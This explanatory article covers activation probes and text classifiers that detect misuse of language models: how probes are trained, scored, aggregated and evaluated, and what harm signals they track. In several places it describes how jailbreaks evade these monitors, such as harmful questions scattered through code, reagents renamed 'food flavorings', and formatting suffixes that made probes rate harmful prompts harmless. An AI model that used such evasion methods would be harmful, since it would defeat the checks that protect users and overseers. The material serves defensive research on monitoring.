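# Activation probes that detect misuse of language models

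## Activation probes, text classifiers and how they are compared

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe takes some of these lists and returns a score. Researchers have trained probes for many properties, including whether a statement is true and whether a response is deceptive. A harm probe scores how likely a request, or a request together with its response, is to be harmful misuse, such as an attempt to get working malware or instructions for a chemical weapon. The usual alternative is a second language model that judges the text. That can work well, but the second model has to process every request too, whereas a harm probe reuses computation the monitored model has already done.

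### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), gives the number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. Both steps add their output to the vector they started from, so the vector after any layer is a running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the latest token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats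 the process.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies open models whose activations each contain between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. In a model with 40 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a 100-token request produces 4,000 activations, or about 16 million numbers.

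Attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones. In the textbook's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the activation for "it" can reflect "chicken" and "road" but nothing that comes later. Therefore, only activations near the end of a request can reflect nearly all of it.

The model must compute these vectors to generate each token. It does so for every request, harmless or harmful, including those it refuses, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. But the activations are in the memory of the machine that runs the model, so only someone who runs the model, or is given access by its owner, can probe it, while a text classifier needs only the text.

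### Why developers monitor, and what text classifiers read

Developers monitor their models for misuse largely because training them to refuse harmful requests doesn't hold up against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it is trained to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an Anthropic model on jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons information. The model alone refused 14% of them, and the system with text classifiers added refused over 95%. This test was automated, and determined human attackers are harder to stop. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) likewise say that Google needs monitoring because current training techniques do not make refusal robust enough.

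Cunningham, Peng and colleagues argue in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* against building the safety check into the model itself, because further training risks side effects on the model's ordinary performance and makes the safeguard harder to patch. A separate classifier can be updated without changing the model.

A text classifier is a separate language model that reads a request or a response and judges it. Developers can make one quickly by prompting an existing model. Kramár and colleagues, for example, attach the user's request to a fixed instruction and take the model's answer as the verdict. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples, takes more work. Sharma and colleagues wrote rules for permitted and restricted content, had a language model generate examples from them, and fine-tuned their classifiers on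 those examples.

An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the response. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built gives a new score after every token, so the system can cut a response off partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited weaknesses in both types. One attack gets past the input classifier by scattering the words of a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asking the model to reassemble them. In another, the attacker has the model refer to reagents as "food flavorings", so the output classifier sees a response that, without the prompt, appears to be about cooking.

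An exchange classifier judges the response together with the prompt that led to it, so its input includes the prompt's definitions of any code words in the response. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack both the exchange classifier and the older pair of classifiers. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. A vulnerability counted as high-risk only if the attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Two vulnerabilities are too few to give a reliable rate, and the two systems guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that the difference in models matters much. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

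Probes differ in the same way. Kramár and colleagues' probes score only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's 2026 probes also score the response as the model writes it. Probes cost less to run than text classifiers because they use vectors that the monitored model has already computed. A text classifier has to run every token through its own layers, and Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost if the classifier is as capable as the monitored model.

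### The linear probe

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, calls the linear probe the most well-studied form. It is one line of arithmetic:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the offset. The dot product w · x is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. Adding b gives the logit, a raw score that can take any value. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) then converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1, which one can treat as a probability. A logit of zero becomes 0.5, while a positive logit leans towards harmful and a negative one towards harmless.

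Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to illustrate the calculation. In this example, the activation is x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the weights are w = (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and the offset is b = −0.2.

w · x + b = (0.8 × 2.0) + (0.3 × −1.0) + (−1.2 × 0.5) − 0.2 = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62

The probe gives this activation a 62% chance of coming from a harmful request. The weights define a flat boundary through the space of activations, and the logit measures how far the activation lies from it and on which side. Tsatsos points out that moving an activation at right angles to w doesn't change the score. For example, adding (3, 0, 2) to the activation above changes two of its three numbers substantially, but the logit stays at 0.5 because 0.8 × 3 − 1.2 × 2 = 0. The probe therefore cannot detect anything the monitored model encodes in such directions.

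The probe uses logistic regression, which is much older than language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, teach it on film reviews, with hand-chosen features such as the number of positive words. The probe's features are instead the numbers the model computes at that layer.

The weights come from labelled examples. A developer runs harmful and harmless requests through the monitored model, stores the activations, and labels the harmful ones 1 and the rest 0. Training starts from arbitrary weights and looks for ones that make the total penalty small. The standard penalty, cross-entropy loss, is −ln(p) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The activation scored at 0.62 would incur a penalty of 0.47 if its request was harmful and 0.97 if it was harmless. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the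 penalty. For logistic regression, each update adds a small step size times (label − p) times x to w, and the step size times (label − p) to b. With the label 1 and a step size of 0.1, the weights in the example become roughly (0.876, 0.262, −1.181) and the offset −0.162. The same activation now gets a logit of 0.74 and a probability of 0.68. Training repeats this over all the examples until the weights barely change. The total penalty is a convex function of the weights, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

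The number of examples a probe needs varies widely. Tsatsos trained on at most 450 prompts, while Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000, half of them attempts to elicit information about biological weapons. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 450 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that a probe has learned something, and only examples kept out of training can show that it has. Tsatsos kept out whole families of prompts at a time, so "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" were removed from the training set together.

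Some more elaborate probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. A request has many tokens, so a probe that scores each token separately also needs an aggregation rule to combine the scores into one.

Linear probes began as a tool for diagnosing image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted them at many depths of several image-recognition networks, without influencing the networks themselves. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed monitoring the safety of language models by reading their internal representations. From 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions, they extracted a direction in the activations of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, that classified new instructions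 with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added a jailbreak suffix that defeated the model's refusals in the vast majority of cases, although nobody had designed the suffix to fool the classifier. The idea reached commercial systems in January 2026, when Kramár and colleagues reported that their findings had informed probes deployed in Gemini, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a linear probe screens every exchange. By October, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) was calling safety monitoring a common production use of probes, citing only Kramár and colleagues for the claim.

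### Threshold, detection rate, false positive rate and AUROC

Probes and text classifiers can both produce a score, so the same measures apply to both. The table shows ten requests with invented scores, sorted from high to low.

| Request | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware that spreads through an office network | harmful | 0.97 |
| Copy the saved passwords from a stranger's browser | harmful | 0.91 |
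| Explain how a captured ransomware sample encrypts files | harmless | 0.84 |
| Get into a neighbour's wireless network | harmful | 0.72 |
| Write a "short story" that contains a usable phishing email | harmful | 0.55 |
| Kill a Python process that has frozen | harmless | 0.41 |
| Check whether a password is strong enough | harmless | 0.30 |
| Reassemble and answer a harmful question hidden in code | harmful | 0.22 |
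| Fix a bug in a sorting function | harmless | 0.12 |
| Suggest a name for a bakery | harmless | 0.03 |

The threshold is the score above which the system flags a request. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the five highest-scoring requests. Four of them are harmful, out of five harmful requests in total, so the detection rate is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. The other is the malware analyst's question, one of the five harmless requests, so the false positive rate is 20%. That question is a hard negative, a harmless example that resembles a harmful one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 avoids flagging it, but the detection rate drops to 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches every harmful request but also flags three of the five harmless ones.

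AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The table has five harmful and five harmless requests, which make 25 pairs. The two top-scoring harmful requests each outscore all five harmless ones, the next two outscore four each, and the question hidden in code outscores two. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

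AUROC can mislead when a classifier is used for monitoring, because it summarizes the whole ranking in one number. Suppose the analyst's question had scored 0.98 instead of 0.84. The AUROC would fall only from 0.80 to 0.72, but the detection rate achievable without false positives would fall from 40% to zero, because a harmless request would now rank highest. Services with heavy traffic need to flag only requests near the top of the ranking, since nearly all of their requests are harmless and even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

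Researchers measure performance in different ways, so their headline figures can't be compared directly. Tsatsos reports ordinary AUROC. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider it unreliable at low false positive rates and use a version that covers only rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets each classifier's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compares the share of attacks that get through. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of misses and false positives, with the heaviest weight on false positives for ordinary requests unrelated to hacking.

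## What a harm probe detects

In most collections of training examples labelled "harmful" and "harmless", the two groups differ in several ways at once. The harmful requests concern dangerous topics, ask for harmful actions, suggest bad intentions, tend to make the model refuse and contain alarming words. The score of a probe trained on these labels could track any of these differences, or a mixture of them.

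### Five possible targets

The five come apart when requests share a subject. All but the last request in this invented table concern one captured malware sample.

| Request | Dangerous topic | Harmful action requested | Harmful intent | Model inclined to refuse | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the sample for deployment on other people's computers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
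| The same request, which a jailbreak disguises as routine maintenance | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| A hospital's security team asks for an analysis, for incident response | yes | no | no | perhaps | yes |
| A criminal sends the security team's request word for word | yes | no | yes | perhaps | yes |
| Tell the sample's history | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Suggest a name for a bakery | no | no | no | no | no |

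A probe that tracks topic would flag both the historian and the criminal, and would repeatedly flag a security company's staff. A probe that tracks wording would also flag the historian but would miss the disguised request. A probe that tracks the model's inclination to refuse would also miss the disguised request, and it may flag the security staff because the model is overcautious.

A probe that tracked the requested action would separate adaptation from analysis and history. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses this criterion, labeling a request harmful if it asks for an action that would materially enable, facilitate or carry out harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone is not enough. But the criminal who copies the security team's message still gets the same label as the team, because the two requests differ only in intent, which isn't in the text.

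### Why a probe cannot verify intent or authorization

Schwarz expresses the problem as a relation:

H = h(T, I, C)

In the formula H = h(T, I, C), T is the text of the request, I is the user's intent, and C is the context of use, including the user's role, the target and whether anyone has authorized the work. H is the resulting label, harmful or harmless. The formula is conceptual, and nobody has estimated h. It means only that the right label depends on all three inputs together, so the same text can be harmful from one person and harmless from another.

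A probe has access only to T, through the activations, so two users who send identical text get the same score. Suppose 1,000 people send the analysis request and one of them plans to misuse the answer. The best score a probe could give all of them is 0.001, the share of senders with harmful intent. Any threshold flags all of them or none. More training data or a more elaborate probe wouldn't help, and a text classifier given only the same request has the same limitation.

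Text often contains clues about intent and context, such as an employer's name, an incident number, or a statement that the target hasn't agreed. A probe can learn to use such clues, but a false claim of authorization produces the same activations as a true one in the same words. Schwarz compares this with intrusion detection, where a monitor that watches how privileged programs behave can miss an attacker who misuses valid credentials. To verify authorization, a system needs information from outside the user's message, such as a record that the provider has vetted the account.

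### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers can more easily investigate whether a probe tracks harmful requests or the model's inclination to refuse them, because they can observe refusals and manipulate activations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did both in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, three open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few marker tokens after the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last marker token. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request, but when the researchers removed the markers, the refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2. Much of the refusal signal therefore seems to form only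 after the instruction ends.

Harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts can't show which property a position encodes, because harm and refusal coincide. The researchers used these ordinary cases only to compute two average activations at each layer, μ₁ for refused harmful requests and μ₀ for accepted harmless ones. They then scored the model's mistakes, the harmful requests it had accepted and the harmless ones it had refused:

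s = cos(x, μ₁) − cos(x, μ₀)

Here x is the activation, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction). At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average, and those for harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless average. At the last marker the pattern reversed, so activations grouped by whether the model refused the request.

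Grouping doesn't show that the model uses either signal, so the researchers also tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Their harmfulness direction was the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the end of the instruction. Their refusal direction was the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, measured at the last marker. In Llama 3, steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction raised refusals to as much as 94%, and the refusal direction raised them to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

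Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. They appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, which normally got a "No", steering along the harmfulness direction began to flip the answer to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

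This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, though the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to every token because it had little effect when applied to the instruction alone. They describe their work as an existence proof and don't claim that larger models behave the same way.

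Later studies mostly agree, with some complications. *HARC* (2026) found that the angle between the two directions depends on the layer, and in Llama 3.1 8B they diverge most in late layers. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer (cosine at most 0.10). The harm signal was also weak. At its strongest, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were 0.95 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of only about 0.75 if both groups followed bell curves of equal width. A trained probe could do better by combining several directions.

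Low cosines are weaker evidence that two directions are separate than they seem, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also used interventions, swapping parts of the activations between matched requests in the open model OLMo 3. Swapping more of the model's representation of moral content changed its moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. So refusal in OLMo 3 appears to depend partly on a harm signal, even though the two are separable. In Llama, by contrast, refusal drew on broader moral content.

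Separating harmfulness from refusal matters for monitoring because a probe that tracks refusal gives a low score to harmful requests that the model has been persuaded to answer. A monitor most needs to catch these requests, since a refused request has already failed. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks using adversarial suffixes or role-play templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Jailbreaks that rephrased the request persuasively could lower the harmfulness signal too, so a probe that tracks harmfulness could still miss some jailbreaks.

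The researchers turned the harmfulness signal into a classifier, Latent Guard, which averages s over all layers at the end of the instruction and flags a request if the result is positive. It detected 42%, 65% and 75% of successful persuasive jailbreaks in the three models, compared with 0%, 7% and 18% for Llama Guard 3, a text classifier. But on template jailbreaks against Qwen2, it detected 54% and Llama Guard 3 detected 91%. Latent Guard improved when the examples used to compute the harmful average also included harmful requests that the model had accepted, which break the link between harm and refusal in the usual training data.

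Fine-tuning a model on up to 400 examples of compliance made it start accepting harmful requests but barely changed its harmfulness signal. A change of subject affected detection far more. On a public moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard detected 22% of sexual content. Adding a small number of examples from that category (50 in the case the researchers describe) raised this to 94%.

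The harmfulness direction varies with the category of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, whereas the refusal directions averaged 0.89. A general harm probe therefore learns a blend of the categories in its training set, and it may only partly detect a category missing from that set.

### Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features

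One way to see what a classifier relies on is to give it inputs that people can interpret. The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here c is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction in the activation. The dictionary may have 16,000 to a million entries, many more than the activation has numbers, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. Each entry is a feature. Training uses no labels, so researchers work out what a feature means afterwards by looking at the texts on which its strength is high. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) showed that the method can extract interpretable features from a production-scale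 model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

A feature classifier is usually the same logistic regression as a linear probe, with the strengths f as its inputs in place of x. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains one on part of a collection of 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, keeping the rest for validation and testing, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

λ(0.9 Σ|wᵢ| + 0.05 Σwᵢ²)

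Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights pushes many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list of features. λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the malware classifier relied on a feature that activates on any mention of ransomware, a developer could see from the list that the classifier had learned to detect the topic.

The feature strengths are computed from the activation, so they can't contain more information than it does, and they usually contain less because the reconstruction is imperfect. Feature classifiers can therefore be more accurate only if they generalise better from limited training data. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reported some signs of this in preliminary experiments at Anthropic on prompts about biological weapons. When trained on synthetic prompts, the two approaches performed similarly on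 most tests, with ordinary probes slightly ahead on prompts written by people. But on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary probe.

The features also revealed a flaw in the training data. One feature, which fired on instructions about academic formatting such as word counts and italics, had a large weight towards "harmless". Bricken and colleagues wrote three suffixes in that style and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. The feature classifier and the ordinary probe both scored almost all 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Both had learned a spurious correlation in the training data between this formatting and harmlessness.

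Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the accuracy claim much more broadly, on 113 classification datasets ranging from grammar to news headlines. For each dataset they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods, then from those five plus feature classifiers. Including feature classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. These classifiers gave no meaningful gain when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. Features also don't reliably carry over between languages. One feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones.

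Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the advantage Bricken and colleagues found for features may have come from a weak comparison. Bricken and colleagues took the maximum value of each feature across the prompt. They did the same for each raw activation value, but a maximum is much less informative for raw values. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared pooled features with an ordinary probe on the last token, the features did better on 19.6% of datasets. When they also compared them with a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, that share fell to 8.7%. They couldn't test the biological-weapons data, so the result there may still be a real exception.

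The most direct evidence on misuse is also negative. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training prompts, and found that they did worse than linear probes. The team then made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In the discussion that followed, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect decomposition into understandable features might not make a classifier generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to include or exclude particular ones. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against the method. He said that either the autoencoders were poor or harmful intent "isn't a true concept" that the model represents.

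There is a stronger case for using features to inspect a classifier than to detect misuse. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, and the formatting flaw is a good example. But sparse autoencoders aren't always necessary, even for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished human from AI-generated text with an AUROC of 0.82, apparently because the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and checking where it scored highest.

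### What accuracy leaves open

The first and last rows of the malware table show why you can't tell from a test score what a probe has learned. The request to adapt the sample has "yes" in all five columns, and the request for a bakery name has "no" in all of them. On a test made up of such requests, a probe that perfectly tracked any one column would get a perfect score. Schwarz's training data was close to this, with openly harmful instructions on one side and ordinary ones on the other. For testing, Schwarz used harder harmless requests, from a collection with many innocent uses of words such as "kill" and "strangle". The activation probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on this test, but a classifier that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs reached 0.976.

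To tell the targets apart, a test needs requests whose label depends on the target. The historian's request separates topic from action, and the disguised request separates action from refusal and wording. When Schwarz matched harmful and harmless requests by topic, the same activation probes' scores fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, so much of their earlier accuracy must have come from something other than the requested action. No test of this kind can show that a probe has learned the sender's intent, because the security team and the criminal send the same words.

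## How a probe turns token scores into one decision

A linear probe can give a logit for every token, but the system has to make one decision about the whole request. Training has a similar mismatch, because a label usually covers a whole request or exchange and doesn't indicate which tokens made it harmful. In a long exchange labelled harmful, most of the text may be ordinary.

The simplest solution is to read one token, usually the last, because its activation can reflect everything before it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of getting one score from a text, and the last-token probe did consistently poorly. To make the last token more informative, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then probed the question's final token.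 This worked about as well as their better method for combining all the tokens, but the monitored model has to process the extra question for every request.

### Mean, moving average and attention

A probe can instead score every token and combine the scores with an aggregation rule. The table shows invented logits for the eight tokens of "Hello there. Write ransomware for me." The token "for" has a high logit because its activation also reflects the word before it, "ransomware." The other columns belong to the rules explained below.

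| Token | Logit | Moving average | Attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −3 | −1.50 | 0 | 0.04 |
| there | −3 | −2.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| . | −2 | −2.13 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Write | 0 | −1.06 | 1 | 0.12 |
| ransomware | 4 | 1.47 | 2 | 0.33 |
| for | 3 | 2.23 | 2 | 0.33 |
| me | −1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.04 |
| . | −2 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.04 |

Mean pooling averages the logits z over all n tokens:

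score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

The eight logits add up to −4, so the mean is −0.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.38. At a threshold of 0.5 the system would not flag the request, because the greeting outweighs the two alarming tokens. Eight more tokens of small talk, each with a logit of −3, would lower the mean to −1.75.

Mean pooling reduces the storage and compute needed to train a linear probe. The probe computes a weighted sum, so the average of its logits equals the logit of the average activation. A developer can therefore store one averaged vector per training example instead of one vector per token.

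An exponential moving average gives recent tokens more weight than older ones. The probe updates it at each token t and keeps the highest value it reaches:

Eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁, with E₀ = 0

score = the largest of E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ

The constant α is the newest token's share of the average. With α = 0.5, the value that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose, each token counts half as much as the one after it. In the example the average peaks at 2.23, a probability of 0.90, so the system flags the request. Text added afterwards can't lower that peak. The averaging also dampens isolated spikes. If "for" had a logit of −3, the peak would be 1.47, whereas a plain maximum would still be 4.

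This rule has two versions. Kramár and colleagues average the logits, as above, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues first convert each logit to a probability and average the probabilities, which would give a peak of 0.79 here. The difference matters when some tokens have extreme logits, because a logit of −20 lowers an average of logits much more than a probability near zero lowers an average of probabilities.

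An attention probe learns how much weight each token should get. It has two lists of weights, q and v, and computes two numbers from each activation x:

sⱼ = q · xⱼ and vⱼ = v · xⱼ

score = (exp(s₁)v₁ + … + exp(sₙ)vₙ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The value vⱼ serves as the token's logit, and the attention score sⱼ determines how much weight it gets. If the values are the logits in the table, the two alarming tokens each get about a third of the weight, and the result is 1.81, a probability of 0.86. Because q and v are separate, the probe can also give a lot of weight to a token with a negative value, such as part of a phrase that makes an alarming word harmless. Kantamneni and colleagues introduced this kind of probe in their work on sparse autoencoders. Later versions often use several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their results.

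McKenzie and colleagues also tried a softmax probe, which has no separate q and weights each token by exp(z/φ), where z is the token's own logit. The temperature φ sets where the result falls between the mean and the maximum. With φ = 5, the value they used, the example scores 0.91. With φ = 1, it scores 3.63, close to the maximum of 4.

The best rule depends on what the probe has to detect. McKenzie and colleagues were looking for "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best and performed about equally well. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues were looking for attempts to get information about biological weapons. They found that the mean did much worse than the moving average,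 because a dangerous passage can be a small part of a long prompt.

Taking the maximum can also cause many false alarms, as Kramár and colleagues found in tests on conversations about hacking. The mean probe missed 63% of the conversations that turned malicious, while the moving-average probe missed 5%. But on harmless conversations about similar subjects, the mean probe flagged 8% and the moving-average probe flagged 75%. An attention probe missed 36% of the malicious conversations and flagged 3% of the harmless ones, though it also had a small neural network in front, so its advantage may not come from the aggregation alone. The researchers had set every threshold on short prompts. A maximum tends to rise as a text gets longer, because each token is another chance of a high value, so a threshold that suits short prompts can be far too low for long conversations. The researchers also designed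 other rules specifically for very long inputs.

Both teams trained the moving-average probe as a mean probe and switched to the moving average after training. This is convenient, but a probe trained under one rule may do badly under another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions for concepts such as truthfulness at the last token, then scored every token and kept the highest score. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. The study didn't test directions fitted on all the tokens, so the result is evidence against mismatched rules but not against token-level scoring in general.

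### Learning from one label per exchange

A probe that scores a response while the model writes it needs a sensible logit at every token. The obvious training method, which gives every token the label of its exchange and uses ordinary cross-entropy loss, works poorly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain why in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using two exchanges with the same harmless opening.

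Suppose two users start with the same question about laboratory ventilation and get the same answer. In exchange A, the user goes on to get instructions for making a toxic gas, so its label is 1. In exchange B, the user asks about replacing filters, so its label is 0. Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so the probe must give the opening the same probability p in both exchanges. The combined penalty for an opening token is:

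−ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.39. If the probe correctly treated the opening as harmless, with p = 0.05, the penalty would be 3.05. Training therefore pushes p towards 0.5 or, more generally, towards the share of exchanges with that opening that later become harmful. That share is a reasonable forecast of how the conversation will end, but a monitor has to decide whether to stop it now.

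Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes. First, they average the logits of the latest 16 tokens before computing the loss:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

One token with a logit of 8 among fifteen at −1 gives an average of −0.44, which still leans towards harmless. The average is usually positive only when several tokens have raised logits. The loss leaves out positions before the 16th token, but for texts shorter than 16 tokens it uses one average over all the tokens.

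Second, they weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / (the sum of exp(z̄/τ) over all positions)

loss = the sum over all positions of wₜ × cross-entropy(label, σ(z̄ₜ))

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour high logits. As τ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring position counts, and at very large τ all positions count almost equally. The researchers used τ = 1, so a position whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times (e³) as much weight.

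A simplified example shows the effect. Each exchange has only two positions, the opening and the ending, and the probe already handles the endings well, with a logit of 3 for the harmful one and −3 for the harmless one. The table compares two possible logits for the shared opening, 0 (a probability of 0.5) and −3 (a probability of about 0.05). The ordinary loss is the average of the losses at the two positions.

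| Loss | Opening at 0 | Opening at −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, exchange A (harmful) | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary, exchange B (harmless) | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| **Ordinary, total** | **0.74** | **1.60** |
| Weighted, exchange A (harmful) | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Weighted, exchange B (harmless) | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| **Weighted, total** | **0.74** | **0.10** |

The ordinary loss is lower when the opening has a logit of 0, and the weighted loss is lower when it has a logit of −3. In exchange A, an opening at −3 contradicts the label and has a penalty of 3.05, but the penalty almost disappears because the ending has a logit of 3, which leaves the opening with only 0.25% of the weight. In exchange B, an opening at 0 has the highest logit, so it gets 95% of the weight and training pushes it down.

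The weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily. Take a harmless exchange with 100 positions, of which 99 have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 3. The ordinary loss is 0.08, because only one position in a hundred is wrong. In the weighted loss, that position gets 80% of the weight and the loss is 2.46. This heavy penalty suits a system in which a single flag stops the response. Weighting positions by the size of the logit regardless of sign wouldn't work, because a strongly negative logit in the opening of exchange A would get as much weight as the harmful ending.

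The weights within an exchange always add up to one, so the opening of a harmful exchange avoids the penalty only if the probe scores another part of that exchange higher. Early in training, when the logits are all similar, the weighted loss behaves much like the ordinary one. The two losses diverge as the probe starts to detect the harmful passages.

The formula resembles the softmax probe's but has a different purpose. McKenzie and colleagues use the weights to combine token scores into one score for a finished text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use them only during training, to decide which positions should influence the probe. After training, their probe smooths its logits with an exponential moving average. This requires storing only one number, while a 16-token window requires storing a list of recent scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues didn't try training with the moving average.

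### Evidence for smoothing, weighting and multiple layers

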